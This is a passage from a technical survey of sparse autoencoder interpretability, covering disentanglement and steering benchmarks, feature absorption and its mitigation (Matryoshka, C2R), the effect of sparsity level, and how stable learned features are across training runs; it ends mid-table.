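Averaging cause and isolation also raises the baseline of the RAVEL score from 0 to about 0.5. If the SAE reconstructs well, a mask that copies nothing scores 1 for isolation and 0 for cause, and a mask that copies everything scores about the reverse. A RAVEL score of 0.6 is therefore only slightly better than the score of a mask that disentangles nothing. The practical ceiling is also below 1. A supervised method with more trainable parameters, which Karvonen and colleagues ran for comparison, reached 0.87.

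SCR and TPP require concept completeness because, after some latents are set to zero, the probe can still detect the concept from any others that carry it. Steering does not require it, since changing a few strong latents can change a model's behaviour even if other latents carry the same concept. Karvonen and colleagues vary the number of latents set to zero from 5 to 500 and concentrate on 20. If a dictionary divides gender among sixty latents, it will score badly when only 20 are set to zero, even if all sixty respond only to gender. A low score can mean either that the latents mix concepts or that the concept is spread across too many latents.

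SCR also takes less time than RAVEL, at roughly 6 minutes per SAE compared with 45, and TPP takes roughly 2. Both are faster because they use stored activations and never run the language model on the altered ones. They therefore measure what a probe can detect in the rebuilt activation, and finding out whether the model itself behaves differently requires a test like RAVEL.

### Steering one concept among four

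Steering means setting a latent to a chosen value while the model runs. Most steering studies look at one concept at a time, so they can show that a latent for science makes the output more scientific, but not whether it also changes the tense or mood. Mueller and colleagues measured both correlation and intervention scores on the same dictionaries, with several labelled concepts.

The sentences came from a grammar that fixes four concepts in each: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set 1,007. Repeating some combinations in the training set could raise the correlation between positive sentiment and science to any level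 up to 1.

The experiments used two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, with four types of SAE trained on each: ReLU, TopK, SpADE and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE). SpADE makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in the activation. An SSAE learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences instead of from single activations. These SAEs were compared with public SAEs trained on ordinary text, an untrained SAE, the raw activations, and linear probes trained on the concept labels.

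The probes had the highest concept MCC until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached about 0.9. Among the SAEs, SSAEs scored highest or close to it, and TopK also did well. Mueller and colleagues chose each concept's latent on the training sentences and measured the correlation on the test sentences, so chance can't explain these scores.

On DCI-ES, every SAE type had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low concept completeness. Most latents responded to a single concept, but each concept was divided among many latents (feature splitting). For most SAE types, probe performance levelled off at about ten latents. The raw activations scored lower than the SAEs on disentanglement, even though they also have far more entries than there were concepts, so the surplus of latents probably doesn't explain all of the SAEs' advantage.

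From these scores, Mueller and colleagues predicted that steering would be selective. If steering failed, they expected the cause to be feature splitting, which would leave a single latent too weak to change its own concept. To test this, they took the latent most correlated with each concept value, such as "science" or "past", and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that only the steering could change the result. They then used a probe on the model's last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every value. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

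Write Δᵢⱼ for the change in value j when the latent for value i is steered. The two scores are:

independence of i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|

selectivity of i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

Both sums leave out all values of the concept that i belongs to, so for "science" they skip the other domains. Independence is high if "science" responds to its own latent much more than to the latents for voice, tense and sentiment. Selectivity is high if the latent for "science" moves "science" much more than it moves those other concepts. The denominators do not include the intended effect, so the scores can exceed 1. The table gives the means, with the best single value in brackets:

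| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M independence | Pythia-70M selectivity | Gemma-2-2B independence | Gemma-2-2B selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
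| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The prediction failed because steering moved unrelated concepts as well as the intended one. For a latent that tracks "science", the sum in the denominator covers seven unrelated values. If steering moved all seven as much as "science", selectivity would be 1/7, or 0.14. A selectivity of 0.29 means that the seven side effects add up to 3.4 times the intended effect, so each is about half the size of the intended effect on average. The formula somewhat overstates side effects, because it counts a shift from present to past twice, once for each tense. Even so, the side effects are much larger than a researcher would expect from a disentanglement score near 1.

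The correlational ranking didn't hold for steering either. SSAEs were at or near the top on concept MCC, but TopK had higher mean selectivity in all four comparisons. However, the SAE types weren't compared under equal conditions. The SSAEs used the last layer and the others used a middle layer. The ReLU SAEs left roughly half of their latents active, so they were barely sparse, while on Gemma-2-2B the TopK SAEs had 99.4% of latents at zero and explained only about 78% of the variance. With one sparsity level per type, it's impossible to tell whether TopK's design or its sparsity made it more selective. A stronger correlation in the training data lowered TopK's selectivity on Pythia-70M but raised it on Gemma-2-2B.

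One possible explanation is that Mueller and colleagues steered the wrong latents. They cite a finding by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov that the latents that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. They therefore repeated the experiment with latents chosen by their estimated effect on the final probe. The effects were larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

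A more likely reason is that disentanglement scores and steering use different parts of the SAE. Disentanglement scores use a latent's value, which the encoder computes. Steering adds the latent's direction, which comes from the decoder, to the activation. A latent may be active only on scientific text while its direction also points partly towards positive sentiment, or towards something that later layers treat as positive sentiment. Correlating the latent's value with the labels would not reveal this.

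### Why additive effects can still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues also asked whether latents interfere with one another. They steered two latents separately, added up the changes in a concept's log-odds, and compared the sum with the change from steering both at once. They did this at five strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times the latent's highest value. If the effects are purely additive, then

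Δᵢ(both) = Δᵢ(first alone) + Δᵢ(second alone)

For "science" and "positive", the sums predicted 98% to 100% of the variation in the actual changes (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), in both models and at both levels of correlation.

Two latents have additive effects when the effect of steering one does not depend on whether the other is also steered. Such latents can still have side effects of any size on each other's concepts. Suppose one latent raises "science" by 4 and "positive" by 2, while another raises "science" by 1 and "positive" by 3. Steering both raises each concept by 5, as addition predicts, but neither latent is selective, because the side effects of 2 and 1 are not zero.

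Much of the additivity follows from the method. An SAE's decoder is linear, so steering two latents shifts the activation by exactly the sum of their separate shifts. Only later layers can make the effects interact. The SSAEs were trained on the last layer, where the linear probe is also applied, so their R² of 1.00 was close to guaranteed. The result is more informative for the other SAEs, because half of the model's layers lie between the steered layer and the probe. It means a researcher can predict the combined effect of steering two latents from their separate effects, including the unwanted ones. Mueller and colleagues conclude more broadly that showing that the parts of two mechanisms do not interact cannot establish that the mechanisms are independent. To establish independence, a researcher has to change one mechanism and check the behaviour that the other is supposed to control.

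The study's sentences come from a grammar and are much less varied than the text on which researchers normally train SAEs. It covers four concepts, each with a few fixed values, so it doesn't test concepts that vary by degree, such as length or formality. Both models are small. The main measurements come from a probe on the last layer, and the paper gives only a few samples of the text the models generate. The selectivity figures come from steering at five times a latent's highest normal value, which may cause larger side effects than ordinary use. Mueller and colleagues present the work as a way to find out why and when steering fails, and leave it to larger benchmarks to measure how often.

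## How the pressure for sparsity changes disentanglement

Researchers once expected a sparsity penalty to keep concepts separate. A theorem supports this for networks that serve many prediction tasks at once. In SAEs, however, the penalty can reward a dictionary for merging two concepts. The two results are compatible because the pressure for sparsity applies to different things in each case.

### Where sparsity separates concepts

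*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) studies a network that turns each input into a list of numbers shared by many prediction tasks. Each task has its own linear predictor, which is a weighted sum of the entries. The paper assumes that the inputs vary in a few true factors, such as an object's colour and size, and that each task depends on only some of these factors. The list is disentangled if each entry is one true factor multiplied by a constant.

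Suppose the factors are colour z₁ and size z₂, and the task is to predict colour. If the entries are z₁ and z₂, the predictor needs only the first entry. If they are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, the list contains the same information, but the predictor has to add both entries and halve the result. The two lists are equally good if the predictor can use any number of entries, but if it can use only one, it can recover colour exactly only from the first, disentangled list. In simulations, disentangled lists had a clear advantage when a task depended on 5% of the factors and there were few training examples, but the advantage disappeared with many examples.

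The main theorem concerns the reverse direction, from sparse predictors to disentanglement. Suppose the network learns from infinitely many labelled tasks, and each task's predictor may use only as many entries as the task has true factors. A network that then fits every task as well as possible must be disentangled, under these assumptions:

- Different predictor outputs lead to different distributions of labels, so the labels reveal the outputs.
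- No factor is always a fixed weighted sum of the others, though factors may be correlated.
- The tasks together depend on all the factors, in enough different combinations.
- Tasks that use the same factors weight them in different ways. If every task involving colour and size predicted their sum, one entry for the sum would be enough.
- For any factor, the tasks that don't use it cover all the other factors between them. If colour and size always occurred in the same tasks, sparsity would give no reason to separate them.

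Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theorem on pictures of simple 3D shapes with known factors. They replaced the strict limit on entries with an L1 penalty, which is easier to optimise. At some penalty strengths the concept MCC was high, even when the factors were strongly correlated. They did not examine how to choose the strength when the true factors are unknown.

The theorem doesn't apply to SAEs, which have no tasks or labels. An SAE's penalty limits how many latents are active on an input, not how many entries a predictor uses. This difference matters when one concept implies another. The theorem still holds in that case if the more general concept sometimes occurs alone, but the SAE's penalty favors merging the two.

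### Feature absorption

The word "short" always starts with S, so the concept "short" (the child) implies the concept "starts with S" (the parent). Suppose each concept has a direction of length 1, the directions are at right angles, and the activation for "short" is their sum. A disentangled dictionary has a latent for each direction and activates both on "short". Another dictionary keeps the parent latent for other words but gives "short" a single latent that points halfway between the two directions. If "short" makes up 5% of the words starting with S, the two compare as follows:

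| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Values on "short" | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 norm on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average L0 on words starting with S | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Average L1 norm on words starting with S | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Words starting with S that the parent latent misses | 0% | 5% |

Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so any L1 penalty favours the merged one. In that dictionary, the parent latent doesn't fire when the child latent does, and the child latent represents both concepts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

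Gradient descent can reach the merged dictionary in small steps. Let δ be the share of the parent's direction that the child latent has taken over. On "short", the parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent has the value √(1 + δ²). Their sum falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1, while the error stays at zero. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that absorption lowers the L1 penalty when directions have a fixed length. The original proof by Chanin and colleagues doesn't fix the length of the child direction, so in that proof the L1 norm falls from 2 to 1. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but merging frees one of its k latents to reduce the error elsewhere.

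Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a four-latent SAE on artificial activations built from four known directions, one for each concept. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four directions. When one concept (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped activating on inputs with both, and the child's latent direction became a blend of the two. The effect persisted in weaker form when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent then still activated on inputs with both concepts, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

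### Measuring absorption and splitting

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always known. Their prompts list a few words with their first letters and then ask for the first letter of another word. In one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent activated on most words starting with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with a probe for the letter S, but the latent was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the S direction from this latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the model was getting the letter from the latent for "short".

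They compute the absorption rate for each letter as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to recognise the letter from the model's activations.
2. Find the latents that represent the letter, starting with the best one. Add another whenever it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found.)
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents activates.
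4. For each such word, estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's score for the correct letter, compared with its average score for the wrong ones.
5. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest contribution points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the next latent's by at least 1.0.
6. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

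Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they think the rate is probably an underestimate. It misses cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or where the parent latent activates weakly, as in the 0.67 example. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another position in the text. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has no absorption, particularly for concepts other than spelling.

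The second step also measures feature splitting. In one SAE, the F1 score for L rose sharply when the probe could use two latents instead of one, because one latent responded to capital L and the other to lowercase l. Splitting tends to increase with dictionary width, so one latent for mathematics in a small dictionary may become separate latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one. Splitting lowers concept completeness, but each latent can still stand for one clear concept. Absorption is harder to notice because the parent latent's strongest examples all look right, and the exceptions appear only when someone looks for cases the latent misses.

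Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. A wider SAE has more room for latents for single words, which can then absorb the letter. Letter latents in sparser SAEs also tended to be right when active but to miss many words, while those in less sparse SAEs found more words but made more false detections.

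### When L0 is too low or too high

Absorption occurs when one concept implies another, or nearly does. If L0 is too low, an SAE also mixes concepts that are only loosely correlated. The resulting wrong dictionary can reconstruct better than the correct one, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment with 50 known directions showed. In a smaller experiment, they used five directions, with an average of two active at a time. One direction tended to occur with each of the other four. They started an SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it at an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2. Each of the four other latents picked up some of the shared direction. When the correlation was negative instead, they picked up a negative amount of it.

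Negative correlations are common in language because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that also contains a small negative component for Harry Potter. Steering with such a latent would push the model in several directions at once, some of which may never occur in normal text. They suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results of steering. It could also have contributed to the side effects that Mueller and colleagues measured, but they used only one sparsity level for each type of SAE, so their results can't show whether it did.

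Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but it did less damage in these experiments than too low an L0. With a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents, while every latent was affected in one trained at 5. SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 learned the correct directions, while those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for evidence of mixing in the dictionary itself. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latent directions. This average rises when many latents contain parts of the same concepts, because their directions become more alike. On the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes restricted to a few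 latents also performed best near 200, across more than 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

The evidence against a very low L0 is stronger than the evidence for 200 in particular. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average similarity barely changed over a wide range of higher L0 values. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to activate too often and others not often enough, which suggests that no single setting suits every latent. In the first-letter experiments, the best single latent for each letter was most accurate at lower values, with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Those experiments used different SAEs and a narrower task, and Chanin and colleagues warn that the best value varied by letter. Unlike a single latent, a probe with several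 latents can also combine the fragments of a concept.

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, claim a more general conflict, which they call "interpretability collapse". They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on a network that compresses small images into ten numbers. The images came from dSprites, which contains grey shapes that vary in five factors, and Shapes3D, which contains coloured scenes that vary in six. During training they lowered the number of active latents from 500 to 50. They measured interpretability by counting the latents that share more than 0.5 of mutual information with at least one factor, and the "dead" latents, which are active on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. At 50 active latents, 34.4% were dead on dSprites and 62.7% on Shapes3D, but MIG showed no comparable collapse.

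Neither count measures disentanglement directly. A latent that shares a lot of information with one factor can also share a lot with another, and a dead latent is wasted capacity rather than a mixture of concepts. Roy and colleagues use MIG to assess the network's ten numbers, not the SAE's latents, which makes its stability less surprising. The paper also reports the first count inconsistently, giving 1,188 in one table and 328 in another for dSprites at 50 active latents.

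The claim that collapse is intrinsic to sparsification doesn't fit results from language models. Jin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE that activated an average of only 100 of its 65,536 latents, a smaller fraction than 50 of 8,192, but only 0.06% of its latents were dead. The image experiments show that a sparse dictionary can waste much of its capacity without a visible change in reconstruction error, but they are weak evidence of whether SAEs for language models will do the same.

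### Dictionaries designed to resist absorption

Raising L0 reduces absorption but leaves more active latents to interpret on each input. Another approach is to change the training loss so that merging features no longer lowers it. A Matryoshka SAE does this with nested dictionaries. In Jin and colleagues' version, the full dictionary has 65,536 latents, and the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest, as must the first 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768.

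Suppose the smallest dictionary, made up of the first 2,048 latents, includes the parent latent for "starts with S" but not the child latent for "short". When this dictionary reconstructs "short", the squared error is 1 if the parent latent is active at 1, because the child's direction is missing, and 2 if the parent latent is inactive, because both directions are missing. An exception in the parent latent therefore increases the error of the smaller reconstruction, even if the full dictionary can make up for it. This protection depends on the order of the latents, and two latents that belong to all the same nested dictionaries can still merge. It can also reduce fidelity somewhat, because the general latents have to serve several reconstructions at once.

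C2R, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, adds a penalty computed across a batch of inputs. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar direction and adds:

ρ² × (‖Zᵢ‖₂ + ‖Zⱼ‖₂)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, with negative values set to zero. Zᵢ is the list of latent i's values over the batch, and ‖Zᵢ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

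In a batch with 100 words starting with S, five of which are "short", separate latents have norms of √100 and √5, which add up to 12.2. With a merged latent, the norms are √95 and √10, which add up to 12.9. The ordinary L1 penalty is lower for the merged version, at 102 against 105, but the sum of batch norms is lower for the separate one because the parent latent is already active on 95 inputs, and activating it on five more adds only 0.25 to its norm. The factor ρ² widens this gap. It is 0 for directions at right angles and 0.5 for the merged latent and its parent, so the penalty on the pair is 0 for separate latents and about 6.5 for merged ones. The same factor keeps the method from combining unrelated concepts.

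The guarantee against absorption is conditional. In this example, the sum of norms first falls slightly as the child latent absorbs the parent's direction, then rises once the child's share exceeds about 19%. Jin and colleagues found that the corresponding condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 pairs of latents with absorption.

They compared several designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 100 latents active on average. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalises similar directions without using the batch norms. The KL score measures how well the model's predicted probabilities survive reconstruction, with 1 for no change and 0 for the damage done by zero-ablation. The absorption rates and KL scores are averages over five training runs:

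| SAE | Absorption rate | KL score | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.117 | 0.037 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.105 | 0.023 |

C2R cuts absorption to about a third of the BatchTopK rate without lowering the KL score. The Matryoshka SAE cuts it to about a fifth. Jin and colleagues rank C2R first among methods that preserve fidelity, but they exclude the Matryoshka SAE from that group because its KL score is only 0.003 lower. In layer 20 of the same model, the two had equal KL scores, and the Matryoshka SAE still had less absorption (0.021 compared with 0.026). It also had less on Llama-3-8B, while C2R had less on Qwen3-8B, where even plain BatchTopK had a rate of only 0.007. Jin and colleagues developed C2R themselves, which makes their good results for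 the competing method more credible.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that if two distinct concepts really have similar directions in the model, C2R's penalty could suppress one of the concepts or push their directions apart.

Both designs also score much higher than BatchTopK on SCR and TPP, but C2R scores about the same as plain BatchTopK on RAVEL. This is probably because reducing absorption and splitting improves concept completeness, which SCR and TPP require but RAVEL does not.

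## Stability of learned features across training runs

All the scores so far describe a single trained dictionary. Training the same SAE again on the same activations with a different random seed produces a second dictionary, which may reconstruct the activations just as well with different latents. A latent that appears in only one of the two may still reflect something real in the model, but other researchers can't count on finding it by repeating the training. This instability is separate from the noise in scoring one fixed SAE twice, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measures.

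### Pairing the latents

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 7 in one dictionary has no special relation to latent 7 in another. A researcher first has to work out which latents correspond:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every direction in the first dictionary and every direction in the second. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
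2. Pair each latent in the first dictionary with a different latent in the second, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility.
3. Average the similarities of the pairs, or count the pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the average PW-MCC, for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient:

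PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/m) max_σ Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_σ(i))|

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the directions in the two dictionaries, σ is a one-to-one pairing, and m is the number of latents. Unlike concept MCC, this score doesn't use labels or the latents' values.

Suppose two dictionaries of three latents have these similarities:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| a₂ | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
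| a₃ | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Both a₂ and a₃ are closest to b₂, but only one of them can be matched with it. Pairing a₂ with b₂ leaves a₃ with b₃, for a total of 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.30 = 2.15. Pairing a₃ with b₂ instead gives 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.40, the highest total of the six possible pairings. PW-MCC is therefore 2.40 / 3 = 0.80, and two of the three pairs pass the threshold.

Some researchers skip the pairing and compare each latent with its nearest neighbour, even if two latents share the same neighbour. In the example, this raises the average to 0.90 and the count to three out of three. The choice matters less in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

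The average and the count can diverge much more. Three pairs with similarities of 1, 1 and 0.07 have a PW-MCC of 0.69, the same as three pairs that each have a similarity of 0.69, but the first set has two matches and the second has none.

### What chance would give

As with concept MCC, choosing the best of many candidates inflates the score, so even unrelated dictionaries score above zero. When a latent's direction is compared with m random directions in an activation with N entries, its similarity to the nearest one is typically a little under √(2 ln m / N). With 768 entries, that is just under 0.16 for 16,384 latents and just under 0.17 for 65,536, so the chance level rises only slowly as a dictionary gets wider. Gemma-2-2B's activations have more entries, which lowers the chance level to just under 0.10 for 65,536 latents.

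At these sizes, chance barely affects a count of pairs above 0.7, but it raises an average. If half the latents have perfect partners and the rest have partners at a chance level of 0.15, PW-MCC is 0.58 rather than 0.50.

Random directions are not an ideal comparison because real directions also cluster. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two trained dictionaries, which keeps its internal arrangement but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7. To check that matched latents behave alike, they also correlated the latents' values across the evaluation text. At the two sparser settings they tested, the median correlation was 0.90 for matched latents, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

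### How many latents two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired latents across the two SAEs twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of latents were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

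Most latents had either a close counterpart or none, with few in between. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew wider, although chance alone would have raised it slightly. It also fell when more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across runs than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose doubt that feature absorption is the main cause of the mismatch between runs, because sparser SAEs have more absorption but also more overlap. Absorption could also be reproducible, if every run merges the same two concepts.

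These figures probably overstate how well independent teams would agree. Lim and colleagues, who also kept the order of the data fixed, point out that this likely makes dictionaries easier to match. A shared seed can have the same effect. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may explain why another group could match latents across layers so well.

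### The case for requiring consistency

Song and colleagues argue that consistent dictionaries are achievable and that researchers should measure consistency routinely. Without consistency, labels that took people a lot of work to assign to latents may be useless after the next training run.

Song and colleagues base their theoretical argument on the spark condition, which holds if no two different combinations of k directions produce the same activation. By a known theorem, if two dictionaries satisfy this condition and both reconstruct a suitable set of examples perfectly with k latents per example, they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. Song and colleagues prove that a TopK SAE satisfies the condition if it reconstructs its training data perfectly and every possible combination of k latent values occurs in that data.

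The theorem's set has k × C(m, k)² examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of m. For 16,384 latents and a k of 20, that is about 10¹³³ examples, far more than any real SAE is trained on. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so dictionaries trained on far less data may still agree, but the theorem can't be used to predict how closely.

In the synthetic experiments with 80 true directions and 160 latents, the SAEs matched the true directions with a score of 0.95, but PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. The surplus latents were near-copies of true directions, and these copies differed between runs. With 800 true directions and only 80 latents, the match to the true directions was 0.75 and PW-MCC was 0.60, because there were too few latents to represent every direction. Low PW-MCC can therefore mean that a dictionary is too large or too small.

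In another comparison, the score for an L1-penalised ReLU SAE may be close to chance. The activations had eight entries and 16 true directions. The ReLU SAE's learned directions had a similarity of 0.63 to the true ones, compared with 0.97 for TopK. The nearest of 16 random directions in eight dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.68, though one-to-one pairing would lower that somewhat.

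On real language models, Song and colleagues trained several designs at several sparsity levels and kept the level with the highest PW-MCC for each:

| SAE | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

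A Gated SAE decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The Matryoshka SAE, which had very little absorption in Jin and colleagues' tests, is much less consistent here than plain BatchTopK. JumpReLU's rank depends on the model.

Averages also hide large differences between latents. In the TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, the mean similarity between a latent and its partner was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. Similar directions usually had similar meanings. A language model rated how alike the explanations of paired latents were on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rating rose from 1.7 for pairs with the least similar directions to 8.3 for those with the most similar.

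The table contradicts Paulo and Belrose on whether TopK or L1-penalised SAEs are more stable. Dead latents probably explain part of the disagreement. They were common in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, and they lower the average stability score without showing that the runs learned different features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) filters out such latents before comparing dictionaries. Song and colleagues also let each design use its own best sparsity level, while Paulo and Belrose compared designs at similar levels.

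### Stability against sparsity and fidelity

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the designs with more runs and reported fidelity alongside stability. In their main experiment they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they calculated the share of the other runs that contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if that share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. The table compares designs on the same layer, all with 16,384 latents:

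| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

This supports Paulo and Belrose's ranking. The ReLU SAE is stable, but it explains less of the variance with 62 active latents than TopK does with 32. JumpReLU has more stable latents than TopK at equal fidelity, but it is less sparse, with 93 active latents to TopK's 80. None of the three designs is best on all three scores.

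Within each design, sparser SAEs are more stable and less faithful. Lim and colleagues found a more extreme version of this pattern with TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. About 64% of latents recurred in both other runs when k was 64, 56% when it was 128, and 3% when it was 256. But at 256, only 21% of latents were active often enough to analyse, and 16% of those were stable. The activation has only 512 entries, so a k of 256 is a weak sparsity constraint.

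Selecting for stability therefore favours low L0, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs blend correlated concepts. Two runs can learn the same blend, which would still count as stable. Song and colleagues suggest choosing k by its PW-MCC, since dictionaries should be inconsistent when k is too low as well as when it is too high, but they warn that high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too low. Their best k for Pythia-160M was 20, the lowest they tried. For Gemma-2-2B it was 80, well below the roughly 200 supported by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence.

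More training doesn't make every feature stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Measuring stability requires several training runs, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to predict stability from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier ranked them correctly 87% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The test excluded latents that recurred in only one of the two other runs, which are presumably the hardest to predict. The most predictive single statistic was crowding, the average similarity of a latent's direction to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents were more stable, although they had expected isolated directions to be easier to find in every run.

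### Archetypal SAEs

In an ordinary SAE, a latent's direction can point anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict each direction to a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first condense the data into 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version allows a small departure from the averages:

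D = WC + Λ

Each row of D is a latent's direction, C contains the cluster centres, W contains the learned weights, and Λ is a learned correction whose size is at most δ.

Fel and colleagues worked with vision models, and the table gives their results for DINOv2 with dictionaries of 2,000 latents. Their stability score is essentially PW-MCC. Coherence measures how similar directions within one dictionary can get, and lower is better. Convex NMF is an older dictionary method that also builds its directions from data points.

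| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.838 |
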